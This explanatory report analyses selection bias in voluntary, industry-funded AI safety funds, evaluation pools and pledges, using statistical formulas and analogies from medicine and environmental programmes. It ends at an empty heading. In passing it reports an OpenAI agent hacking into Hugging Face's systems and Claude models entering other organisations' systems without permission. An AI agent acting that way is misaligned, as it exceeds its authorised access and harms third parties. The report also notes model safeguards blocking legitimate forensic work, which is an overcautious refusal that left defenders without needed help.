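# Selection bias in voluntary, industry-funded AI safety research and evaluation pools

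## What is a voluntary safety pool, and how can selection bias it?

A voluntary safety pool is an arrangement in which companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models share the cost of safety research, or open their models and practices to outside testing, without being legally required to. These companies are called developers, and those that build the most capable current models are called frontier developers. Selection bias is the error that arises when participants differ from non-participants in what is being measured. If careful companies join a pool and careless ones stay away, the pool's figures will make the whole industry look safer than it is, even if every member reports honestly.

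### Funds, evaluation pools and levies

Some pools are research funds, which collect money from several contributors and give it out as grants for safety research. One example is the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a fund of more than $10 million started in October 2023 and backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors.

Another kind of pool is the evaluation pool, in which several developers give outside organisations access to assess their models or practices under a shared arrangement. For example, five developers might agree to give the same three testing groups early access to every new model, under one set of rules. The testing groups are the pool's evaluators. An evaluator who works inside a developer, with access to some of its internal systems and staff, is an embedded evaluator.

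A voluntary contribution is a payment that a company could have declined to make. For example, member firms pay fees to fund the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit set up in 2023, but no law requires them to join. A levy is a payment that the law requires from every company in a defined group. For example, a law could require every company that trains models above a certain size to pay 0.1% of its yearly revenue.

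### The choices that shape a pool

Several people make choices that affect a pool's findings before outsiders read them. The first choices determine membership, which depends on the organiser's entry rule as well as on the companies. For membership, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum made this definition broader than the current state of the art to include more companies. Still, a developer whose best model doesn't meet it would seem to be ineligible, however well or badly the developer handles safety.

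Companies that do qualify choose whether to join. Some may prefer free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared good (here, the research) that others pay for. Others may be deterred by the first-entry cost, a one-off cost of joining or applying that returning participants no longer bear. Adverse selection occurs when the companies most likely to join are those with the most to hide or the most to gain from the cover of membership.

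Someone then has to decide which evaluators and researchers to admit. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case from heart medicine that shows how much this choice can matter. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to judge drugs against irregular heartbeat. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard used death as the main outcome, which meant waiting years for results. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks. Drug companies sought out researchers who used the quick measure. When Winkle found a potential for deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. The quick measure slowly became the default, even among researchers without industry money. Then in 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By one estimate,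 they had already killed tens of thousands of patients, perhaps hundreds of thousands. The companies had only needed to choose Morganroth, whose views were the same before and after he began to work with industry.

Once admitted, evaluators work on the models and questions the pool offers. A developer might submit its newest model or last year's, the version the public uses or one without its safeguards, and the results could differ a lot depending on the choice. Limits on eligible questions narrow the research further. The Frontier Model Forum intends the remaining money in its fund for narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks, so a researcher with a broad question would have to look elsewhere for funding.

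The last choice is what to release. The Catalog of Bias entry *Industry Sponsorship bias* lists leaving statistically nonsignificant results unpublished and reporting outcomes selectively among the ways a sponsor's interests can bias a study. Both can happen in a pool whose members may veto or delay publication.

### How far members can differ from the industry

Let Y be the quantity that someone wants to know about each developer, say its number of safety incidents a year. Let J be 1 for a developer that joins the pool and 0 for one that stays out. Then:

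E[Y | joined] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, J) / P(J = 1)

Here E[Y] is the mean of Y over all developers in the industry, and E[Y | joined] is the mean over members only. The left side is therefore the error from using the members' average as the industry's. P(J = 1) is the share of developers that joined. Cov(Y, J) is the covariance of Y and J, which is the average of Y × J over all developers minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive if developers with many incidents joined more readily, negative if they joined less readily, and zero if joining was unrelated to incidents.

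The equation follows from the fact that Y × J equals Y for a member and 0 for everyone else. The members' mean is therefore the industry-wide average of Y × J divided by the share that joined. Subtracting E[Y] and putting both terms over P(J = 1) leaves the covariance of Y and J in the numerator. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng uses the same equation, in different notation, for surveys and large datasets. He stresses that the result is exact because it is only algebra and requires no assumptions about how the members came to join.

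In a hypothetical industry of ten developers, six have 2 incidents a year and four have 8, so the true mean is (6 × 2 + 4 × 8) / 10 = 4.4. Five of the low-incident developers and one of the high-incident developers join a pool.

| Incidents a year | Developers that joined | Developers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 |

The six members have 18 incidents between them, a mean of 3.0, which is 1.4 below the true mean of 4.4. The formula gives the same difference. The average of Y × J over all ten developers is 18 / 10 = 1.8, and the product of their separate averages is 4.4 × 0.6 = 2.64. The covariance is therefore 1.8 − 2.64 = −0.84, and dividing it by the average of J gives −0.84 / 0.6 = −1.4.

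If the six members leave and the four outsiders join, the pool has one developer with 2 incidents and three with 8. Its mean is 6.5, which makes the industry look worse than it is by 2.1. The covariance is the same size as before but has the opposite sign, +0.84. Because only 40% of developers are now members, the bias is 0.84 / 0.4 = 2.1. Adverse selection would produce this kind of pattern. To tell whether a voluntary pool's figures are too optimistic or too pessimistic, one therefore has to know something about why companies joined.

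The same formula works at the other stages if J stands for a different choice. For example, if the member with 8 incidents in the original pool of six blocks publication of its results, the published mean drops from 3.0 to 2.0. That is less than half the true figure, although every published count is correct.

*Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives another formula for the gap. It shows that when a survey cannot reach people without internet access, the bias equals the share of people left out times the difference between the averages for those inside and those outside. For the invented pool, that is 0.4 × (3.0 − 6.5) = −1.4. In a real industry, nobody could get the 6.5 from the pool's own records, because outsiders have not reported their incidents. Any statistical correction has to get that number from somewhere else.

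Meng also splits the gap into three factors: the correlation between Y and joining, the standard deviation of Y (how widely developers differ), and √((1 − f) / f), where f is the share that joined. In the invented pool these are about −0.58, 2.94 and 0.82, and their product is again −1.4. The gap disappears if everyone joins, if all developers have the same Y, or if joining is unrelated to Y. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), which uses this decomposition, notes that the correlation is the only factor an analyst has any control over. Even that control is weak in a voluntary pool, because developers decide for themselves whether to join. Bethlehem makes the same point about web surveys that people choose to fill in, where the researcher does not control the selection.

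Bethlehem calculates the largest possible bias in an average as the standard deviation times √(1 / f − 1), where f is the fraction that participates. With 60% of developers inside, the invented pool's average could be off by at most 2.4 incidents, reaching that limit if all six low-incident developers joined and nobody else did. The limit rises quickly as participation falls. A survey with a 70% response rate can be off by at most 0.65 standard deviations, but the limit was 8.61 standard deviations for a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 people, roughly 1.3% of adults, chose to complete.

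That Dutch survey was large, but size gives less protection against selection bias than one might think. In a large American study of the 2016 election, Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support in the study. Because the electorate is so big, even this tiny correlation would have made answers from about 2.3 million people no more accurate than answers from a true random sample of about 400. An industry of ten developers is too small to magnify a tiny correlation in this way, but one developer's decision to join can change the result a lot. If one more high-incident developer joined the invented pool, the gap would halve, from −1.4 to about −0.7.

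Organisations that volunteer are a closer parallel than voters, and the best evidence about them comes from electricity utilities. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott analysed 111 randomised trials of energy-saving programmes run with the company Opower, covering 8.6 million American households. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated how well the programme worked at the next 101. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt it, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also began with heavy users of electricity, so the effect fell as they extended the programme to others. Randomisation prevented bias in the comparison within each site, but not in which sites joined first. The size of Allcott's error does not carry over to AI developers, but the mechanism plausibly does, since the companies that join a safety pool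 early may well be those for which good results come most easily.

### Selection bias, funding effect, agenda bias and conflict of interest

Meng's equation holds only where the recorded values are reliable. Suppose that all ten invented developers join, but evaluators who hope for another contract record only half the incidents. The pool reports a mean of 2.2 instead of the true 4.4, even though the selection gap is zero because no developer is missing. This error is a funding effect, a tendency of sponsored studies to reach results that suit the sponsor, regardless of who does the work.

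The term comes from medicine, where, according to *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012), social scientists compared related drug studies and found that outcomes correlated with the funding source. The fullest count is in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues of 75 papers on drug and device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, though the reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers unaware of who gets which treatment.

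A correlation of this kind does not prove that money changed anyone's results, because sponsors also choose whom to fund. Holman and Bruner built a computer model to separate these two effects. In it, 20 researchers compare a drug with no treatment, which is slightly better (a success rate of 50% against 45%). Each researcher's method makes the options look somewhat better or worse than they are. Industry funds researchers whose methods favour the drug by more than a set margin, and the money lets them run more trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the newcomer copies an existing researcher's method, with more productive researchers more likely to be copied. Funding never directly changes anyone's beliefs or methods. Even so, the community settled on the better option less often once industry money came in, and less often still as the sums grew. When all researchers used the same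 method from the start, there were no differences for industry to select on. Selection alone can therefore move a field towards conclusions that favour its sponsors, and Cochrane's figures could reflect both selection and a funding effect in the strict sense.

Agenda bias is a tilt in which questions get studied, rather than in the answers. All ten developers might join, and honest evaluators might accurately count every rude reply from a chatbot, while nobody checks whether thieves could steal the models. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% dealt with lack of physical activity as a health risk and 10% with highly processed food. Studies on exercise may be sound, but they reveal little about the effects of highly processed food. At a workshop recorded in the National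 Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero of the University of Colorado treated influence over the agenda as a source of bias in its own right. Telling agenda bias from a legitimate focus takes judgement, however. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on serious threats to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and whether that is a bias depends on what one thinks the public most needs to know.

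Unlike these, a conflict of interest need not involve any error. Krimsky (2010), in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*, quotes the political theorist Dennis Thompson's definition: "a set of conditions" under which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to influence professional judgement unduly. Evaluators who take a developer's fee have a conflict of interest from that day, whatever they later conclude. In the heart-drug affair, many researchers with industry funding had such a conflict, but they still played leading parts in the trial that exposed the drugs and published a result their sponsors did not want.

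Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest. Krimsky considers it necessary but insufficient, because it lets readers sort studies by who paid for them but does not correct the studies. It helps even less against selection bias, because an evaluator's disclosure form lists the companies that paid, not the three high-incident developers that never joined.

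## Which AI companies have joined, and which have stayed out?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each joined six of the seven voluntary arrangements in the table below. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have each joined between one and five, and no Chinese developer has joined any.

Four of the arrangements require members to contribute money or staff time. The Frontier Model Forum charges membership fees, while the AI Safety Fund and the British government's Alignment Project collect money for research grants. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched in July 2026, commit to building and sharing security software. The other three are pledges, which a company can sign without paying: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

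| Developer | Costly: Frontier Model Forum | Costly: AI Safety Fund | Costly: Alignment Project | Costly: Open Secure AI Alliance | Pledge: EU code | Pledge: White House Accord | Pledge: Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – (attended) | Yes |
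| Google | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Amazon | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – (attended) | – |
| Meta | Yes | – | – | – | Refused | Yes | – |
| xAI / SpaceX | – | – | – | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | – |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| IBM | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Hugging Face | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Mistral AI | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Cohere | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
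| Chinese developers | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that the published lists do not name the company. The Forum's list dates from June 2025 and the code's from August 2025, so companies that joined later could be missing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Elon Musk signed for xAI. The White House's December 2026 list, in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, instead names SpaceX, the Musk company that took over xAI. The table counts xAI and SpaceX as one developer.

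### The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed six members in June 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies fund the organisation and also supervise it, through representatives on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, but says it does not lobby.

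The Frontier Model Forum's four founding members are the only companies listed as contributors to the AI Safety Fund. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum later, which may be the only reason they aren't listed. The philanthropic money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and from Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Forum puts the total at more than $10 million but doesn't say how much each donor gave, so outsiders can't tell whether companies or philanthropists supplied most of the money.

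The Meridian Institute, a non-profit separate from the company donors, managed the fund until June 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum, which is the donors' own association, then took over.

It is too early to say whether this has changed who gets funded. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including several universities and two organizations that test AI models, Apollo Research and SecureBio. The calls for proposals had gone out in late 2024, while Meridian was still in charge, so the round spanned both administrators and does not allow a clean comparison between them.

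### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, runs the Alignment Project, a fund that companies contribute to. The fund supports research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK-led effort to improve AI safety*, new commitments in February 2026 brought its total to more than £27 million, of which OpenAI will provide £5.6 million. Microsoft also joined then, but the article gives no figure for its share. By that point, about 60 research projects in eight countries had won grants, and the organisers expected to open a second round later in the year.

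When the British government announced the launch in July 2025, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were already among the backers, along with public research funders and Schmidt Sciences, which also gives to the AI Safety Fund.

OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the total, or more than $7 million at early-2026 exchange rates. That single pledge to the British Alignment Project equals well over half the amount the AI Safety Fund raised from eight donors. A mixed fund can continue after losing a company donor, at least if the public money stays. The Alignment Project therefore probably depends less on any one developer than its list of famous backers suggests, but the OpenAI figure alone is not enough to work out the full split between public and company money.

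The two funds' backers also overlap heavily. All the company money comes from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all belong to the Forum. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI support both funds, so treating the funds as separate signs of support across the industry would count these three companies twice.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The largest of the four costly arrangements, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has a very different membership. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 with 36 other founders, and Raj lists them all in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*. Only a minority of the founders are mainly AI developers. The others include the bank Capital One, the delivery company DoorDash, the engineering group Siemens and many sellers of security and business software. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta are absent. Microsoft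 is the only company in both the Alliance and the Forum.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed days earlier helps to explain this. One of its AI agents had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate the attack, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked the forensic work. It instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Nvidia presented the Alliance as a way to give defenders open tools they could control themselves.

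A company that sells access to closed models has less reason to join such a group, so its absence is only weak evidence that it cares less about security. The number of founders, 37, is also a poor measure of how much work they do. Members contribute tools and staff time rather than a fixed fee, so one founder could do a hundred times as much work as another.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

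Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all missing from Nvidia's Alliance, are planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on it with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

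This evidence does not support claims that the Standards Authority for Frontier AI has already launched. On 28 September, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, still described it as a plan and added that The Next Web had not independently verified The Information's report. The companies had not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have. The table therefore has no column for it.

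The plan is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the Authority would support outside groups that test models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out what developers' voluntary commitments mean in practice and set qualifications for auditors. The working group disagreed over whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some members wanted this because they thought the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had too few resources.

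The Authority would be a full evaluation pool if it arranged tests for several developers under one set of rules. None of the seven arrangements in the table is one yet. The two research funds share money, and the pledges mostly leave each developer to make its own arrangements with evaluators.

Which companies would be included is unsettled. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's report, Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, but the Authority itself would write the benchmarks that decide this. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a barrier for competitors, especially open-source developers, who might get little say in the rules.

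However, Meta's absence would be only partly the founders' doing. The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but 李 reports that this plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. If the Authority opens without Meta, outsiders will struggle to tell how much of the company's absence is due to the Authority's rules rather than Meta's own choice.

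### Three sets of signatures

Some developers that have not joined the funds have signed pledges, though what signing means varies by pledge. The EU's code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. The list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025 had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Cohere and many small European firms. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had publicly refused to sign, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements another way.

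President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. No law enforces the Accord, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner and then wrote the draft.

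Meta has joined some efforts and stayed out of others. It turned down the EU's code and does not appear among the donors to either research fund. But it pays fees to the Forum, and Zuckerberg had a part in the Accord, which Meta reportedly drafted.

Membership in the Accord could also become more demanding than it was at signing. In December 2026 the White House said that each signatory had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. By 31 January 2027, each would also have minimum standards for internal controls in place and would aim to have its board committee review compliance. Auditors could get real access to a company's models and records, but since each company will hire its own, there will be no common set of evaluators, and results may not be comparable across signatories.

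The Paris call of 9 November 2026 has the most mixed group of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, four civil society organisations and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added the governments of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The declaration remained open to new endorsements, so some of the difference may reflect when each list was updated. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian text does not.

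*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken part in the discussions.

The signatories promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut the models down, including during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already restricts what outside testers can see could plausibly sign without changing anything. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, and the Canadian technology site BetaKit noted that nobody had yet explained how the commitments would be enforced.

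One promise in the Paris text could matter more for selection bias. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would make their results easier to compare. The repository would still contain nothing from Google or Meta unless they joined, and someone would have to decide which findings were too sensitive to publish.

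Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three pledges in full. Attending an event is weaker evidence than any of these signatures, as Microsoft and Amazon showed at the White House. The same caution applies to the Dumfries House Principles, non-binding guidelines that King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended, but their attendance does not commit the companies to anything.

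### Which developers are missing

Open-weight developers have joined some of these efforts. Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, which all publish open models, signed the Paris call. Its text covers both preserving the benefits of open-weight development and dealing with the risk that users remove a model's safeguards. Several other open-weight developers helped found Nvidia's Alliance. None of these companies is in the Forum or among the known company donors to the two research funds. If the funds' donors have any influence over what gets studied, developers of closed models will have most of it.

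Smaller companies show a similar pattern. Seven of the ten companies on Canada's list for the Paris call are much smaller than OpenAI or Microsoft, and most of the code's early signatories were smaller still. None of these smaller companies appears among the Forum's members. They may not be able to afford the fees or may not have a model that meets the Forum's definition of the frontier, so their absence is poor evidence of how much they care about safety.

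The gap is widest for Chinese developers, who appear on none of the seven lists. Their absence matters well beyond China because their open-weight models run all over the world. The model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack came from a developer outside all of these arrangements. Being absent from a list does not necessarily mean a developer refused to join. The White House Accord was a deal between an American president and American companies, so no Chinese firm had a realistic chance to sign it.

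Hosts also influence who appears on the other lists. Nvidia's Alliance drew companies that favour open tools, and apart from the American giants, France attracted mostly European and Canadian firms. A missing company may not have been invited, so it is worth checking this before treating its absence as a decision to stay out.

### Why so few companies cannot settle the matter

Of the eight large American developers in the first eight rows of the table, five have contributed to at least one research fund, and three of those five signed the Accord. Meta, Nvidia and xAI have contributed to neither fund, but all three signed the Accord. One possible interpretation is that companies sign pledges as a substitute for contributing money.

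Eight companies are far too few to show whether signing is related to contributing. Microsoft and Amazon are the only two that did not sign, and both are contributors. But two companies picked at random from the eight would both be contributors 36% of the time (10 of the 28 possible pairs). Only a perfect split would be hard to attribute to chance. For example, if only three companies had signed and all three were non-contributors, the probability of that happening at random would be 1 in 56.

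The main difficulty is that these eight companies differ in so many ways that there are more plausible explanations for why some fund less shared research than there are companies to test them on. Chance is a smaller problem, because the eight are close to the whole group of giant American developers. Meta and Nvidia might fund less because they earn most of their money from something other than selling AI models, but that is also true of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have contributed. Zuckerberg and Huang have both opposed new AI rules, which might explain the difference better, or might have the same cause.

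The size of the possible bias also depends on which companies count as the industry. The Forum's six members are 75% of the eight large American developers. By Bethlehem's formula, the members' average on any measure of safety could differ from the average for all eight by at most 0.58 standard deviations. If the industry were instead a hypothetical 20 developers worldwide, including Chinese and European ones, the same six members would be 30% of it and the limit would rise to 1.53 standard deviations. A claim that the Forum represents "the industry" could therefore be much less accurate for the larger group.

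Membership lists also cannot show whether members are more careful than outsiders, because they record who joined but not how safely anyone behaves. Public reports of incidents do not settle the question either. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents of their own. All three companies signed the Accord. The other three signatories may have had fewer such incidents or may just have disclosed fewer.

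## Why does a company join or stay out?

A company has a commercial reason to join a safety pool if the benefits of membership itself outweigh the burdens. Shared research is rarely a commercial reason to join, because companies can usually read the results without paying. Whether members are safer or riskier than outsiders therefore depends on which companies benefit most from membership. Members of Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry, polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same lines of business.

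### Free-riding and private benefits

Suppose five developers each decide whether to pay $1 million into a research fund. Each payment buys research worth $300,000 to every developer, including those that didn't pay. If all five pay, each gets research worth $1.5 million and comes out $500,000 ahead. But a developer that pays alone loses $700,000. If the other four pay, the fifth gets research worth $1.2 million without paying, and would be only $500,000 ahead if it paid too. Whatever the others do, paying leaves a developer $700,000 worse off, so nobody pays and each forgoes the $500,000 it would have gained if all had paid.

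The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) summarises his argument that a large group needs sanctions to prevent free-riding, but that in a small group one or two members may value the shared good enough to pay more than their share. In the example, if each payment bought research worth 1.1 to the largest developer, that company would pay even if nobody else did.

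Companies may also pay because they fear the effort will collapse without them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, cite theoretical work by Dawson and Segerson in which a critical number of companies keep a voluntary programme going even though others free-ride. Suppose the invented fund closes unless at least four developers pay. If exactly four pay, each gets research worth 1.2 for a payment of 1 and would get nothing by leaving, so all four have a reason to stay, while the fifth developer still gets the research free.

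Without such a threshold, a developer needs a private benefit, one that only members get, to make joining worthwhile. A private benefit of 0.7 would exactly cancel the loss from paying. The table shows what happens when the five developers have different private benefits.

| Developer | Private benefit of membership | Joins? | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | Yes | 0.6 + 1.2 − 1 = 0.8 |
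| B | 0.8 | Yes | 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | No | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | No | 0.6 |
| E | 0.1 | No | 0.6 |

Only A and B join, and the three free-riders do better than B. The table does not include how safe any of these developers is. The pool's figures become biased when either safer or riskier developers tend to gain more from membership.

In AI, the most likely private benefits are a better reputation, influence over standards, access to shared information and protection from regulation. Protection from regulation is a private benefit only if regulators treat members differently, as they do with signatories of the European Union's code of practice. If a pool persuades lawmakers that they don't need a new law, outsiders escape the law too. Jennifer Nash makes this point about trade associations, whose lobbying can help companies that never joined.

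The benefits of a better reputation can reach outsiders in the same way. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to King and Lenox, most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for careless firms' accidents. Improving the industry's image would have helped every firm in it. A badge that only members may display, by contrast, can set them apart from other firms. One factory manager told Potoski and Prakash that the site flew a flag for its environmental certificate (*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, 2005). But a badge loses its value if everyone has it, so the members of a voluntary pool may not want the whole industry to join.

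Influence is easier to keep from outsiders. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for example, would presumably have more say in its benchmarks than companies that joined later. Information stays private only as far as members keep it to themselves, as they might when they warn each other about a new way to get round a model's safeguards. A small developer with few safety staff might value such warnings more than a large one would, even if the large one has more to contribute.

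### When silence counts as bad news

Free-riding explains why a company might avoid paying for research, but a company that joins an evaluation pool also lets outsiders see how safe its models are. Economists argue that nearly every company should agree to this, through a process called unravelling.

In a simple example, five developers have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Customers pay more for a model they believe is safer, and they know that every developer has a score. If nobody publishes, customers can only assume the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 are better off publishing. Customers then know that the three silent developers average 30, so the one with 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the one with 30 publishes. Customers now know that the last developer has 10, whether or not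 it publishes.

Not all companies behave like this. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research on why sellers often fail to disclose quality and whether governments should make them. The two assumptions in the example that matter most for AI are that publishing costs nothing and that outsiders know who has a score.

Suppose that publishing costs a developer as much as it would gain from 25 extra points. The developer with 90 still publishes, because customers would otherwise assume it had the average score of 50. The other four average 40, so the developer with 70 gains 30 points by publishing and does so too. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 would gain only 20 points. It stays silent, and customers treat it like the developers with 30 and 10. The published scores average 80, although the average for all five developers is 50.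 Silence in this case does not mean that a model is dangerous, because a middling developer has the same reason to stay silent as the worst one.

Now suppose that publishing is free again, but there are five more developers that have never tested their models. Suppose also that their scores would average 50, like those of the original five, and that outsiders cannot tell an untested developer from one that is hiding a score. The developers with 90, 70 and 50 publish. Those with 30 and 10 stay silent, as do the five untested developers, and the average for these seven is (30 + 10 + 5 × 50) / 7, or about 41. The two with low scores do better by staying silent because customers think they may not have been tested.

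Trade secrets are one source of disclosure costs in AI. A thorough evaluator may need to see how a developer trained a model or how its safeguards work, and a rival could use those details if they leaked. This cost may be unrelated to the model's safety. It may be highest for the developer with the best techniques, which would then have a reason to stay out even if its results were good.

Legal liability can discourage testing as well as publication. If an evaluator finds that a model gives useful help with a weapon and the developer releases the model anyway, the evaluator's report could become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer can avoid creating that evidence by not running the test. When a developer publishes no result, outsiders therefore can't assume the result was bad, because the developer may not have tested the model and may not know what it can do.

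Evidence on how strongly fear of liability affects companies is limited, but Potoski and Prakash tested something similar with ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management. Certification usually involves outside auditors, who might find legal violations. About 25 American states protected companies that promptly disclosed and corrected violations found in audits, but factories in those states were not measurably more likely to get certified than factories elsewhere. Fear of liability may still matter more to AI developers than it did to these factories, because lawsuits over AI could be much more expensive than fines for air pollution.

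If a company is listed on a stock exchange, a bad evaluation could lower its share price, but investors could also sue if managers hid a serious danger. Investors also have good reason to ask what a company hasn't told them, which makes silence riskier. A pool could add to this pressure by publishing a list of every evaluation that begins, including those whose results stay secret. Everyone would then know which developers had a result to disclose.

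### Do the safer or the riskier companies join?

If outsiders can see how well each member performs, the safest developers gain the most from joining. They would join first, and the pool's figures would be too optimistic until riskier developers followed, a process called unravelling. But if all members look alike from the outside, membership is worth more to a company with something to hide. King and Lenox describe such a programme as a "smoke screen". After an accident, a company could even cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. This adverse selection would make members look worse than the industry as a whole if anyone measured them accurately.

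Too few AI developers have joined pools to show which prediction is right. Voluntary environmental programmes have had hundreds or thousands of members, and regulators recorded how much both members and non-members polluted.

#### Responsible Care

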